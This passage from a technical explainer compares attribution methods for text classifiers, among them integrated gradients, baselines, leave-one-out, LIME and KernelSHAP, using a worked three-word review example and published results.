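Integrated gradients has all six properties. It uses only the function's gradients, which don't depend on how the network computes the function. An input with no effect has a slope of zero everywhere, so its share is zero. The integral of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the integrals, so the shares for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of each model's shares.

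Other methods have most of these properties. A path that adds "awful" first, then "terrible", then "slow" gives (1, 0, 0.3), and reversing the first two gives (0, 1, 0.3). Both results satisfy completeness, because the proof above works for any path with the same endpoints, but they fail symmetry, because "awful" and "terrible" play identical roles and get different scores. The 2017 paper claimed that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that only the straight path also satisfies symmetry.

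For the first part, Sundararajan and colleagues relied on a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants when the total depends on how much each one demands. Integrated gradients corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the theorem doesn't apply to neural networks. The theorem assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative. But a network's output can fall as an input rises, so saliency scores must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative scores also allows paths that double back.

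For example, suppose $f = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The path first goes round the square, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), and then runs straight to (1, 1). The loop adds 1 to the score of $x_2$ and subtracts 1 from that of $x_1$, and the straight part adds 0.5 to each. The final scores are −0.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, but $x_1$ has a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output in the square.

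Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no score may be negative if moving inputs from the baseline towards the text never lowers the output. For smooth functions, a method satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it averages over paths that never double back. They extended the result, with some conditions, to networks with ReLUs.

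They also corrected a smaller claim, that completeness implies sensitivity. This is true of integrated gradients but not of methods in general. In integrated gradients, a token that equals its baseline always scores zero, so if only one token differs, it receives the whole change. But a rule that always gives the entire change to the first token is also complete, and it scores the second token zero even when only that token differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey still state the implication without this qualification.

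The second part of the claim also had a gap. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit Lerma and Lucas with pointing out that symmetry restricts a path only when two inputs have equal values in the text and equal values in the baseline. A method can follow the straight line in those cases and take a different path in others. To rule this out, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add the requirement that changing an input's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match must not change the scores. This forces the path to have the same shape for all inputs and baselines. Integrated gradients is then the only method that satisfies symmetry among those that follow a single path without doubling back.

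Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove three more uniqueness results from other sets of axioms. One uses proportionality, which requires each input's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For example, if a classifier has only the capped term, $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, proportionality gives "awful" and "terrible" 0.5 each. The rule makes sense for investors who put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for saliency scores.

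### One function, two defensible answers

Shapley values, another method from the theory of cost sharing, also satisfy all six axioms in the table. An input's Shapley value is the change in the output when that input is switched from its baseline value to its actual value, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be switched one at a time. This is an average over many paths, so the uniqueness result for single paths doesn't exclude it.

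Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley values on $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$, so the output equals $x_1$ and its gradient with respect to $x_2$ is 0. Integrated gradients therefore gives (1, 0). Shapley values average over the two orders in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be raised. Raising $x_1$ first changes nothing, because $x_2$ is still 0, and raising $x_2$ then adds 1. In the other order, raising $x_1$ adds the 1. The average is (0.5, 0.5).

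There are good arguments for both answers. At (1, 3), a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output and a small change in $x_2$ has no effect, which supports a score of zero for $x_2$. But the output would be zero without $x_2$, so that score hides the output's dependence on it. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

A weakness of integrated gradients is that a tiny change in the input can shift the entire score from one feature to another. For the same function, the scores are (1, 0) at (1, 1.01) and about (0, 1) at (1.01, 1), while the Shapley values stay at about 0.5 each. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients can be unstable in this way when a network contains ReLU or maximum functions, and that smoother functions limit how fast the scores can change.

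In another example, $x_1^{100} x_2$ with both inputs at 2 and a baseline of zero, Shapley values split the output equally, while integrated gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of it, in proportion to how many times each input appears in the product. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the integrated gradients split fairer, but they doubt that a single best method exists. The axioms are most useful for ruling out bad methods. The choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values depends on whether a developer cares more about bottlenecks or about everything the prediction required.

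### What stands for "no word"

For text, the choice of baseline usually matters more than the choice between paths. In the made-up review, suppose the baseline contains "terrible" but not the other two words. The capped term is already at its maximum, so the scores become (0, 0, 0.3). The score for "awful" falls to zero, although the classifier and the review are the same. These scores correctly divide the change from "terrible" to "awful terrible slow", which is only 0.3.

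A real classifier has no input that plainly means "no words". Its output for the baseline should be neutral, but Sundararajan and colleagues warn that this isn't enough, because a photograph can be altered imperceptibly to score zero for a class. The equivalent for text might be a review that mixes praise and complaint equally. Its logit may be near zero, but the evidence it contains would affect the attribution scores of every review compared with it.

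The zero vector is a common baseline. Cui and Fan argue for an all-zero input for images, saying that people and models both read an image from its pixel values, for which zero is the implicit reference. This argument doesn't transfer well to text, because a zero pixel means darkness but a zero embedding has no agreed meaning. The stronger defence for text is the 2017 argument that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, though this depends on how the particular model was trained.

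In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) reject the zero vector, random tokens and arbitrary masks as baselines. They argue that such inputs never appear in a model's training, so its output on them reflects guesswork rather than the role of the missing word. They accept a stand-in for a missing word only if training included it. Their company, Guide Labs, builds Steerling-8B, a language model trained to restore texts in which a random share of the tokens, up to all of them, is masked, so for this model the mask does mean "no information at this position".

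BERT's [MASK] token only partly meets that condition. BERT was pretrained to predict masked words from their context, but only about 15% of the tokens were selected for prediction, so a text made up entirely of masks is unlike the pretraining data. Bastings and colleagues add that training on the classification task doesn't normally use [MASK]. Still, in most of their tests on BERT, a [MASK] baseline with logits found more of the planted shortcuts than a zero baseline did.

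The embedding for unknown words does appear during training on the task, but there it represents a rare word rather than the absence of a word. If rare words in the training reviews were mostly the names of little-known actors, the classifier may have learned to associate the token with a label.

Padding tokens fill out short texts so that a computer can process texts of different lengths together. Their embedding may not be a neutral baseline, even though they mark positions without words. Classifiers usually ignore those positions, so training does little to make the embedding's effect neutral. Using it as a baseline puts it in positions that the classifier does process.

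Whatever the baseline, a token whose embedding equals its baseline scores exactly zero, regardless of its influence, because its embedding doesn't change along the path. With an unknown-word baseline, every unknown word in the text therefore scores zero. Lundstrom and colleagues mention the same problem with using a black baseline for a picture of a blackbird. Developers can also use this effect deliberately. In their translation experiment, Sundararajan and colleagues left the markers for the start and end of the sentence unchanged in the baseline so that those markers would receive no credit.

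Averaging the scores over many baselines, such as other inputs from the training data, avoids relying on a single baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the averaged scores add up to the output at the text minus the average output over the baselines. For reviews, the scores therefore describe how a text differs from a typical one. A drawback is that the method pairs tokens by position, so it compares the fifth word of one review with the fifth word of another.

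### Points between words

The straight path between the baseline and the input is a problem even when both endpoints are well chosen. The vector halfway between [MASK] and "awful" does not belong to any word, and every token in the text is at such a point at the same time. Sarpong and Commey note that training data do not constrain a model's gradients in regions the data never reach. Madsen and colleagues' objection to untrained inputs also applies here, because masking during training exposes a model to the mask itself but not to the vectors between the mask and a word.

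A word's score can depend heavily on these points. In the made-up classifier, "awful" scores 0.5 because the cap takes effect when both words are at half strength, and the classifier's behaviour on actual reviews does not determine that figure.

To stay closer to real text, Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a bent path whose intermediate points lie near the embeddings of actual words. They reported better results than ordinary integrated gradients on several sentiment data sets, in automatic tests and with human judges. The path still runs from baseline to text, so completeness holds apart from approximation error. But its shape depends on where the word embeddings lie, so it lacks the fixed shape that the uniqueness result uses to single out the straight line. The intermediate texts are still unnatural,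 because a sequence of points near words need not form a sentence.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) scores one token at a time. It starts with that token masked and integrates along the line from the mask to the word, keeping all other words as they are. Enguehard reported that this explained several language models more effectively than the original method.

This variant changes only one token's embedding, so by completeness the scores for the numbers in that embedding must add up to the output for the full text minus the output with that token masked. Two forward passes give this difference without gradients. Apart from a common rescaling, the sequential score equals the effect of masking one word. In the made-up review, with masking treated as absence, it gives (0, 0, 0.3), the same as the plain gradient. Because the variant keeps the other words in place, it loses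 the ability to credit two words when either one alone has the same effect as both.

### When a zero baseline reproduces gradient × input

A result from Bastings and colleagues suggests that integrated gradients can also fail without any visible sign. They measured how often each method ranked planted shortcut tokens at the top, for three data sets and three kinds of shortcut. On BERT, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same figures to two decimal places in all nine combinations, for both logits and probabilities. On an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, the two methods often differed, and in one case their figures were 0.35 and 0.67. Bastings and colleagues conclude that on BERT a single step from the zero baseline is as good as 100 or 1,000 steps, but they don't explain why.

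Layer normalisation offers a possible reason. The derivation that follows is an inference, not a finding of theirs. BERT normalises its input vectors before the first attention layer, and normalisation cancels any change in a vector's length. Suppose, then, that multiplying all the input vectors by a positive number $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged:

$$f(\alpha x) = f(x)$$

Taking the gradient of both sides with respect to $x$ gives $\alpha\, \nabla f(\alpha x) = \nabla f(x)$, and so

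$$\nabla f(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \nabla f(x)$$

Everywhere on the line from zero to the text, the gradient points in the same direction and differs only in size. With $m$ steps and $\alpha = k/m$, the score becomes

$$\text{IG}_i \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{m}{k}\, \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i = \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}\right) \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

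This is gradient × input multiplied by the same factor for every token, about 5.2 for 100 steps and 7.5 for 1,000, so the number of steps doesn't change the ranking. The argument also holds for the probability, which stays constant along the line whenever the logit does.

BERT adds a vector for each token's position to its word embedding before normalising, so the argument holds only if the path scales the whole sum. If the path shrinks only the word embedding, the position vector stays at full length, the direction of the sum changes, and $f(\alpha x) = f(x)$ no longer holds.

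The other difficulty is that meeting the condition exactly would leave no ranking to reproduce. Layer normalisation treats each token separately, so if it cancelled length perfectly, every token's gradient × input score would be zero. In real layers, the small constant $\epsilon$ leaves each token a small score. By the formula for layer normalisation, this score scales along the path as $1/\alpha^3$ instead of $1/\alpha$, as long as the variance of the shrunken vectors stays far above $\epsilon$. That factor is also the same for all tokens, so the ranking would survive, provided that rounding errors are smaller than the scores.

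The identical figures are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it, since equal success rates don't require equal rankings. An easy, direct check is to halve the input vectors and see whether the logit changes. If it doesn't, almost the whole change from $f(0)$ to $f(x)$ happens very close to the baseline, before the first of the 100 or 1,000 evenly spaced points. The sum then misses that change, and the scores fail to add up to $f(x) - f(0)$. A developer who looked only at the ranking might mistake its stability as $m$ increases for convergence, but could detect the error by checking the completeness gap.

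## LIME and word removal: effects of deleting words

Gradient scores use the slope at one point in the embedding space, and integrated gradients use slopes along a path between two points. Deleting a word and running the classifier again is a more direct test of whether the word mattered. This method needs no gradient, and every input is a string of actual words.

### Deleting one word at a time

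Leave-one-out deletes one token, keeps all the others and records how much the output falls:

$$\text{score}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without token } i)$$

The full review "awful terrible slow" has a logit of 1.3. Deleting either "awful" or "terrible" leaves the logit at 1.3, because the other word reaches the cap alone. Deleting "slow" lowers it to 1.0. The leave-one-out scores are therefore (0, 0, 0.3).

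The gradient gives the same scores here, but the two methods don't always agree. If the cap were 1.5 instead of 1, the gradient for "awful" would still be 0, since the two words together exceed the cap. Deleting "awful" would lower the capped term from 1.5 to 1, so its leave-one-out score would be 0.5. Leave-one-out misses a word only when the remaining words are enough to keep the output the same.

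Each score is the exact difference between the outputs with and without the word. However, the scores needn't add up to the classifier's output. In the made-up review, they add up to 0.3 out of 1.3. When words affect the output only in combination, the sum is too large. For example, if a classifier outputs 1 for a text containing both "not" and "good" and 0 otherwise, deleting either word lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each word scores 1 and the sum is 2.

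Deleting "awful" and "terrible" together lowers the logit to 0.3, which shows their joint effect. A developer who doesn't know which words overlap would have to try every pair, or 124,750 deletions for a text of 500 different words. Testing every larger group is infeasible, since even 30 words have more than a billion subsets. LIME deletes a random sample of these subsets and summarises the results with one number per word.

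### LIME step by step

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier on altered copies of one text. The surrogate for text is a weighted sum with one coefficient for each word, and these coefficients are the importance scores. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the procedure for a text with $d$ distinct words:

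1. Draw a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, with every number equally likely.
2. Choose $s$ of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of each.
3. Run the classifier on the shortened copy and record its output $y$.
4. Give the copy a weight $\pi$ that is larger the more words it keeps.
5. Repeat these steps $n$ times, then fit the surrogate to the $n$ outputs.

For the fit, each copy becomes a list of ones and zeros, where $z_j = 1$ if word $j$ is still present. The weight depends on the cosine distance between this list and the list of all ones that represents the full text. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and here it depends only on the share of words deleted:

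$$D = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{s}{d}}, \qquad \pi = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The kernel width $\nu$ controls how fast the weight falls as the copy loses words. With an unlimited width, all copies count equally.

The fit is a ridge regression. It chooses an intercept $\beta_0$ and coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimise the weighted squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j^2$$

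Mardaoui and Garreau report that LIME defaults to 5,000 copies, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ and a kernel width of 25. The code multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so a width of 25 corresponds to $\nu = 0.25$ in the formula. With thousands of copies and a few dozen words, the penalty has almost no effect. The LIME library's current documentation still lists the same number of copies and kernel width, with cosine distance and ridge regression as defaults.

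With these settings, the surrogate is only loosely local. The procedure deletes about half the distinct words on average, and a copy that has lost half its words still gets a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.98 for one that has lost a tenth and 0.02 for one that has lost nine tenths. The surrogate therefore describes the classifier's behaviour on heavily cut texts as well as on near copies of the original.

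The library also shortens the explanation, by default to ten words. It chooses them by the size of their coefficients in a preliminary fit, then refits the surrogate with only those words. The original version by Ribeiro and colleagues selected words differently, but it also limited their number because people can't take in hundreds of coefficients.

### Scoring the made-up review

The library explains probabilities, but this example uses the logit because it is easier to check and to compare with the earlier scores. A three-word review has only eight versions, including the full text and the empty one. If we fit a linear model to all eight, with equal weights and no penalty, each word's coefficient is the average logit with the word minus the average logit without it. The capped term is always 1 when "awful" is present. When "awful" is absent, the term is 1 in half of the versions and 0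 in the rest, so "awful" scores 0.5, and "terrible" gets the same score. "Slow" always adds 0.3, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), the same as those of integrated gradients with an empty baseline.

LIME first chooses how many words to delete, so a third of its copies lose one word, a third lose two and a third lose all three. The eight versions therefore don't appear equally often. This sampling never produces the full review, but the library adds it to the sample once.

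| Words kept | Logit | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| awful, terrible | 1.0 | 1/9 |
| awful, slow | 1.3 | 1/9 |
| terrible, slow | 1.3 | 1/9 |
| awful | 1.0 | 1/9 |
| terrible | 1.0 | 1/9 |
| slow | 0.3 | 1/9 |
| none | 0 | 1/3 |

In a three-word text, the presence of each word is uncorrelated with that of the others under this draw. With unlimited kernel width and no penalty, each coefficient is therefore again the average with the word minus the average without it. For "awful", the average with the word is (1.0 + 1.3 + 1.0)/3 = 1.1. The average without it is (1.3 + 1.0 + 0.3 + 3 × 0)/6 = 0.433, where the empty copy counts three times because it is drawn three times as often as each of the others. The score for "awful" is the difference, 0.667. For "slow", the averages are 0.967 and 0.5, so the score is 0.467. LIME's scores for the three words are about (0.667, 0.667, 0.467).

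"Slow" adds 0.3 to every copy that contains it, but its LIME score is 0.467. The extra 0.167 comes from the capped term, which doesn't involve "slow". Two thirds of the copies with "slow" also contain "awful" or "terrible", but only half of the copies without it do, because the empty copy is so common. The regression can't represent the cap, so it assigns part of this difference to "slow".

Subtracting a word's LIME coefficient from the classifier's output predicts the effect of deleting that word if the classifier behaves like a weighted sum near the input. A post in the LIME code repository applies this to a newsgroup message that a classifier gives a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. "Host" and "NNTP", two words from the message's header, have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12, so subtracting both gives a predicted probability of about 0.31 without them. In the made-up review, this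 method can fail badly. With scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), it predicts a logit of 0.8 after "awful" is deleted, but the actual logit remains 1.3. It correctly predicts 0.3 when both strong words are deleted.

### What the theory establishes

Mardaoui and Garreau asked whether LIME gives sensible scores for classifiers simple enough that the right answer is known. They first proved that, as the number of copies grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings, and derived a formula for those values.

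The formula satisfies linearity, as integrated gradients does, so a developer can split the made-up classifier into the capped term and the term for "slow" and score each separately. A developer can split ensembles such as random forests, which average many decision trees, in the same way.

For a classifier that outputs 1 when a given word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0. For small decision trees, it gives high scores to the words in the rules and scores near zero to the rest. One example classifier outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a long text with unlimited kernel width, the formula gives "food" about 0.7 and the other two words about 0.2 each. That order is reasonable, since "food" alone makes the output 1, while the other two words do so only together.

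They also studied linear classifiers that use TF-IDF values, which measure how often a word occurs in a text, adjusted for how rare it is in the whole collection. The ideal score for a word is its weight in the classifier times its TF-IDF value. LIME's score is approximately 1.36 times this product. The constant is the same for all words, so it doesn't affect their ranking. It exceeds 1 because the classifier rescales each text's vector of values to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain.

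For tables of measurements, earlier work had proved that LIME gives a score of zero to any input the model does not use. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove this for text, and the made-up review shows that it is false for short texts, since the capped term does not depend on "slow" but still adds 0.167 to its score. Their formula shows that this error shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. With unlimited width, the capped term adds $1/(d(d-1))$ to the score of every word it doesn't contain, which is 1/6 for three words and about 0.001 for thirty. If the review had 27 more words, all neutral, LIME's scores for "awful", "terrible" and "slow" would be about (0.501, 0.501, 0.301).

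These results support using LIME on classifiers that check for words or add up their weights, but give much less support for using it on BERT. The convergence proof needs little more than a bounded output, so it should extend to neural networks, but it only shows that the scores approach fixed values. How useful those values are depends on how well a weighted sum can describe the network's response to missing words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a classifier may be so non-linear near a text that no faithful linear surrogate exists.

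### The effect of kernel width

At the default width, LIME's ranking of the made-up review is reversed:

| Method | "awful" | "terrible" | "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Unweighted fit to all eight versions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| LIME's draw, unlimited width | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.467 |
| LIME's draw, default width | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Only two copies lack both "awful" and "terrible" and so show their joint effect: the empty copy and "slow" alone. The default width gives them weights of 0.0003 and 0.24, compared with 0.76 for copies with two words left, so their low outputs hardly affect the fit. The reversal occurs only in very short texts. With 27 neutral words added, the default width gives coefficients of about (0.36, 0.36, 0.30), which again ranks "awful" and "terrible" above "slow".

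The kernel width can also change explanations of longer texts. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one review against the kernel width. It was negative at $\nu \approx 0.1$, meaning that the word counted against the prediction, and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. According to the documentation of ELI5, another library with a version of LIME, changing the neighbourhood size can produce opposite explanations.

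Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found a related effect in artificial tables of numbers, where they knew which features mattered in each region of the data. LIME for tables adds random noise to the inputs instead of deleting words. With the default amount of noise, LIME mostly picked out features that separate the regions. When they reduced the noise to a tenth of the default for one data point, LIME found the three features that mattered in that point's region.

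Each explanation was correct for some neighbourhood, so no single width is right. The width determines whether the scores describe the effect of removing a few words or many. A developer can at least repeat the fit with several widths, which needs no new queries to the classifier because only the weights change. If the sign of a word's score changes between widths, the score is poor evidence that the word supported the prediction.

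### Variation between runs

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same text can give different scores. If the classifier is itself a weighted sum of word indicators, any sufficiently varied set of copies gives the same coefficients, apart from the small effect of the penalty. The variation comes from the part of the classifier's behaviour that the surrogate can't fit, which affects the coefficients differently from sample to sample.

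In the made-up review with unlimited width, the score of 0.667 for "awful" has a standard error of about 0.007 with 5,000 copies and 0.07 with 50. Mardaoui and Garreau saw the same pattern when they ran LIME 100 times on reviews of restaurants and other businesses. The scores varied widely with 50 copies and stayed close to the theoretical values with 8,000.

Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem gives a number of copies that guarantees stable scores, but it is far too large to use. It grows as the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and extremely fast as the kernel gets narrower. For 30 distinct words and the default width, the full statement of the theorem requires more than $10^{90}$ copies. They suspect that the number of words matters much less in reality, and they saw no loss of accuracy when they moved from a review with 29 distinct words to one with 52. The evidence that 5,000 copies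 are enough is therefore experimental and comes from simple classifiers on fairly short texts.

Zhang and colleagues tested LIME's stability on newsgroup posts, using a naive Bayes classifier that separated posts on electronics from posts on cryptography with 92% accuracy. They ran LIME 100 times on each of two posts and recorded the top three words. For one post, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. For the other, it chose mostly uninformative words. On a second task, separating posts on atheism from posts on Christianity, LIME could select different words for the same post in different runs.

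They treat the uninformative words as a reason to doubt the explanation or the classifier, but the experiment can't show which is at fault. A naive Bayes classifier may well rely on words that seem meaningless to a reader, in which case those words are a faithful explanation. Stable scores don't show which is at fault either. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical without making the scores more accurate, and a large sample can converge on scores that still misdescribe the classifier, as happens with "slow". Repeated runs with different seeds show only whether the gap between two words in a ranking is larger than the sampling noise.

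### Erasing a word or replacing it

By default, the LIME library treats a text as a bag of words. It gives each distinct word one score and deletes all its occurrences together. This helps when a word is repeated. If a review contains "awful" five times and one occurrence is enough for the classifier to label it negative, deleting any single occurrence changes nothing, but deleting all five shows the word's effect.

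*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) shows how much this choice can matter. It compares LIME with Anchors, a method that looks for a small set of words whose presence almost guarantees the prediction. Anchors treats each position separately and replaces the word there with "UNK" half of the time. The paper's classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For a review with four occurrences of "very", Anchors reported both words, but with a fifth occurrence it reported only "good".

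If Anchors keeps only "good" fixed, all four occurrences of "very" disappear with probability 1/16, so the prediction holds in 93.75% of the copies, below the 95% that Anchors requires by default. With five occurrences, the prediction holds in 96.9% of the copies, so Anchors no longer needs to keep "very" fixed. LIME removes every "very" at once, so it gives "good" and "very" equal scores however often they occur.

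The bag-of-words setting ignores position, so the two occurrences of "good" in "not a good film but a good cast" get a single score even though they play different roles. The library's documentation advises switching to one score per position if the classifier uses word order, as BERT does. In that mode, LIME replaces each removed word with "UNKWORDZ", or another string the developer supplies, instead of erasing it, so the remaining words keep their places.

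That string is a poor stand-in for a missing word in BERT, which would split it into several pieces. A developer can supply the [MASK] token instead, though it has the same weaknesses here as in a baseline. Erasing the word needs no stand-in, but it shifts the later words and can reverse the meaning, as when "not a good film" loses its "not". A large change in output is correct in that example, because "not" did matter. Erasing becomes a problem when the classifier errs on the shortened text for reasons unrelated to the deleted word, such as the text's length.

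Other implementations differ. The LIME module of ferret, a library for comparing explanations of language models, masks tokens by default. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* keeps LIME's width of 25 but scores each position separately. Two developers who both report "LIME scores" may therefore have run the classifier on quite different texts.

LIME also splits the text differently from the classifier. By default, it splits at every character that isn't a letter, digit or underscore, and it can delete only the words between these characters. An exclamation mark therefore never gets a score, even if the classifier depends on it. In "7/10", LIME treats the two numbers as separate words and keeps the slash in every copy. A developer who suspects that the classifier uses punctuation as a shortcut has to supply a different splitting rule.

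### Texts unlike any in the training data

Removing half the words from a review usually leaves text that nobody would write. The classifier still returns a probability, but its training gives little reason to trust that output. Integrated gradients has the same problem when it evaluates the classifier at points between word embeddings. LIME's altered copies do consist of real words, and they are not very unusual inputs for a classifier that only counts words. For a network that depends on grammar and word order, many copies may be far from anything in the training data. Leave-one-out has less of this problem because each of its texts differs from the original by only one word.

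LIME's own quality measure doesn't detect this problem. The library reports $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For the unweighted fit to the made-up review, $R^2$ is 0.70, and the surrogate is off by 0.25 on all eight versions. A low value warns that a weighted sum doesn't describe the classifier, but a high value shows only that the surrogate fits the altered copies. According to the ELI5 documentation, generating these copies is the main issue with LIME, and a good fit may just mean that the copies were too easy. For example, if a classifier gives nearly every fragment the same output, a surrogate can imitate it well without capturing how it treats complete reviews.

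Most proposed fixes change either the copies or the surrogate. Some variants of LIME generate copies that resemble the training data instead of deleting words independently, and others replace the weighted sum with another simple model, such as a small decision tree. A tree could represent "awful or terrible" exactly, but it would no longer give one score per word. More realistic copies can make a word's contribution harder to measure. If a generator replaces "awful" with "dreadful", the output barely changes, and the result measures the choice between the two words more than the contribution of either. Another option is to train the classifier on texts with randomly masked words, so that incomplete texts resemble its training data. This follows the condition that Madsen and colleagues set for baselines, but the explanation then applies to a different classifier from the one trained without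 masks.

### KernelSHAP and Shapley values

KernelSHAP also fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs on texts with missing words, as Lopardo and Garreau note, but it gives most weight to copies that keep very few or nearly all of the words. It also forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on the full text and on the empty one. With these weights and constraints, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. When words join the made-up review one at a time, "awful" contributes 1 if it comes before "terrible" and 0 if it comes after, so averaging over all orders gives scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). The unweighted fit to all eight versions happened to give the same result. If a classifier output 1 only when all three words were present, that fit would give each word 0.25, while the Shapley values would be 1/3 each and add up to the full output. LIME has no such guarantee, because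 its weights come from a chosen distance and width instead of from requirements on the scores. KernelSHAP still depends on what replaces a missing word, and for longer texts it must sample the subsets, so it shares LIME's problems with unnatural texts and random variation.

### Cost and access

Leave-one-out runs the classifier once on the original text and once with each token removed, so a 500-token text needs 501 forward passes. LIME's default is 5,000 passes regardless of the text's length, although longer texts may need more for stable scores. Integrated gradients usually needs far fewer passes than LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies in under three seconds on a laptop. The same number of queries takes much longer with a large neural network, and is expensive if a service charges for each one. Explaining another class requires no new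 passes, because LIME can fit another regression to the same outputs.

LIME doesn't need access to the classifier's weights or gradients. The library needs only a function that takes texts and returns a probability for each class. This function can use a neural network, a random forest or a remote service, and it can include steps that have no gradient, such as spelling correction. If a service returns only a label, LIME can fit its surrogate to ones and zeros instead. Leave-one-out is much less useful then, because deleting a single word seldom changes the label, so most scores would be zero.

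## Whether the methods estimate the same quantity

The table lists the scores for "awful terrible slow". All of them explain the logit, and the methods that need a baseline use the empty review.

| Method | "awful" | "terrible" | "slow" | What a score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Response to a small change in the word, with the full review in place |
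| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Effect of deleting the word from the full review |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | The word's share of the change from the empty review to the full one |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Average effect of adding the word, over all orders of adding words |
| Surrogate, eight versions weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Average effect of the word over all combinations of the other words |
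| LIME, unlimited width | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.467 | The word's coefficient in a fit to randomly shortened copies |
| LIME, default width | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.48 | The same coefficient, with more weight on copies that keep more words |

Two methods can give equal scores without measuring the same thing. The gradient and leave-one-out scores are equal when the cap is 1 but differ when it is 1.5. With a cap of 1.5, integrated gradients, Shapley values and the equally weighted surrogate all give "awful" a score of 0.75.

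Integrated gradients and the surrogate can also give different scores. The functions $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 x_2$ have the same output for every actual review, because each input is 0 or 1 and squaring changes neither number. A method that only deletes words must therefore score them identically. Integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) for the first and (0.67, 0.33) for the second, because it also uses slopes at values such as 0.5, where squaring changes the result.

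### One slope, averaged in different places

Apart from LIME's, all the scores in the table are averages of the slope of the logit with respect to the word. The methods differ in where they take the average. For "awful", three of them are

$$\text{gradient} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(1,1,1)$$

$$\text{leave-one-out} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(t,1,1)\,dt$$

$$\text{integrated gradients} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(t,t,t)\,dt$$

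Leave-one-out moves "awful" from 0 to 1 while keeping the other two words in the text, whereas integrated gradients moves all three words together. The equally weighted surrogate averages four integrals in which only "awful" moves, one for each way of keeping or deleting "terrible" and "slow".

The slope for "awful" is 1 while $x_1 + x_2$ is below the cap and 0 above it. The slope is therefore 0 everywhere leave-one-out averages it, 1 on the first half of the integrated gradients path, and 1 in the surrogate's two integrals without "terrible". The slope for "slow" is 0.3 everywhere, so every average of it is 0.3. LIME's higher scores for "slow" come from its uneven sample of copies.

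In a linear model every slope is constant, so it doesn't matter where a method averages the slope. If $f = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ and zero represents an absent feature, then gradient × input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out, Shapley values and an unpenalised surrogate all assign feature $i$ the value $w_i x_i$.

The plain gradient gives $w_i$, which can rank the words differently. Suppose $f = 0.2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where $x_1$ counts "dull" and $x_2$ counts "awful", and a review contains "dull" three times and "awful" once. The gradient scores are (0.2, 0.5), while the other methods give (0.6, 0.5). One more "awful" would raise the logit more than one more "dull", but the three occurrences of "dull" contributed more to this review's logit.

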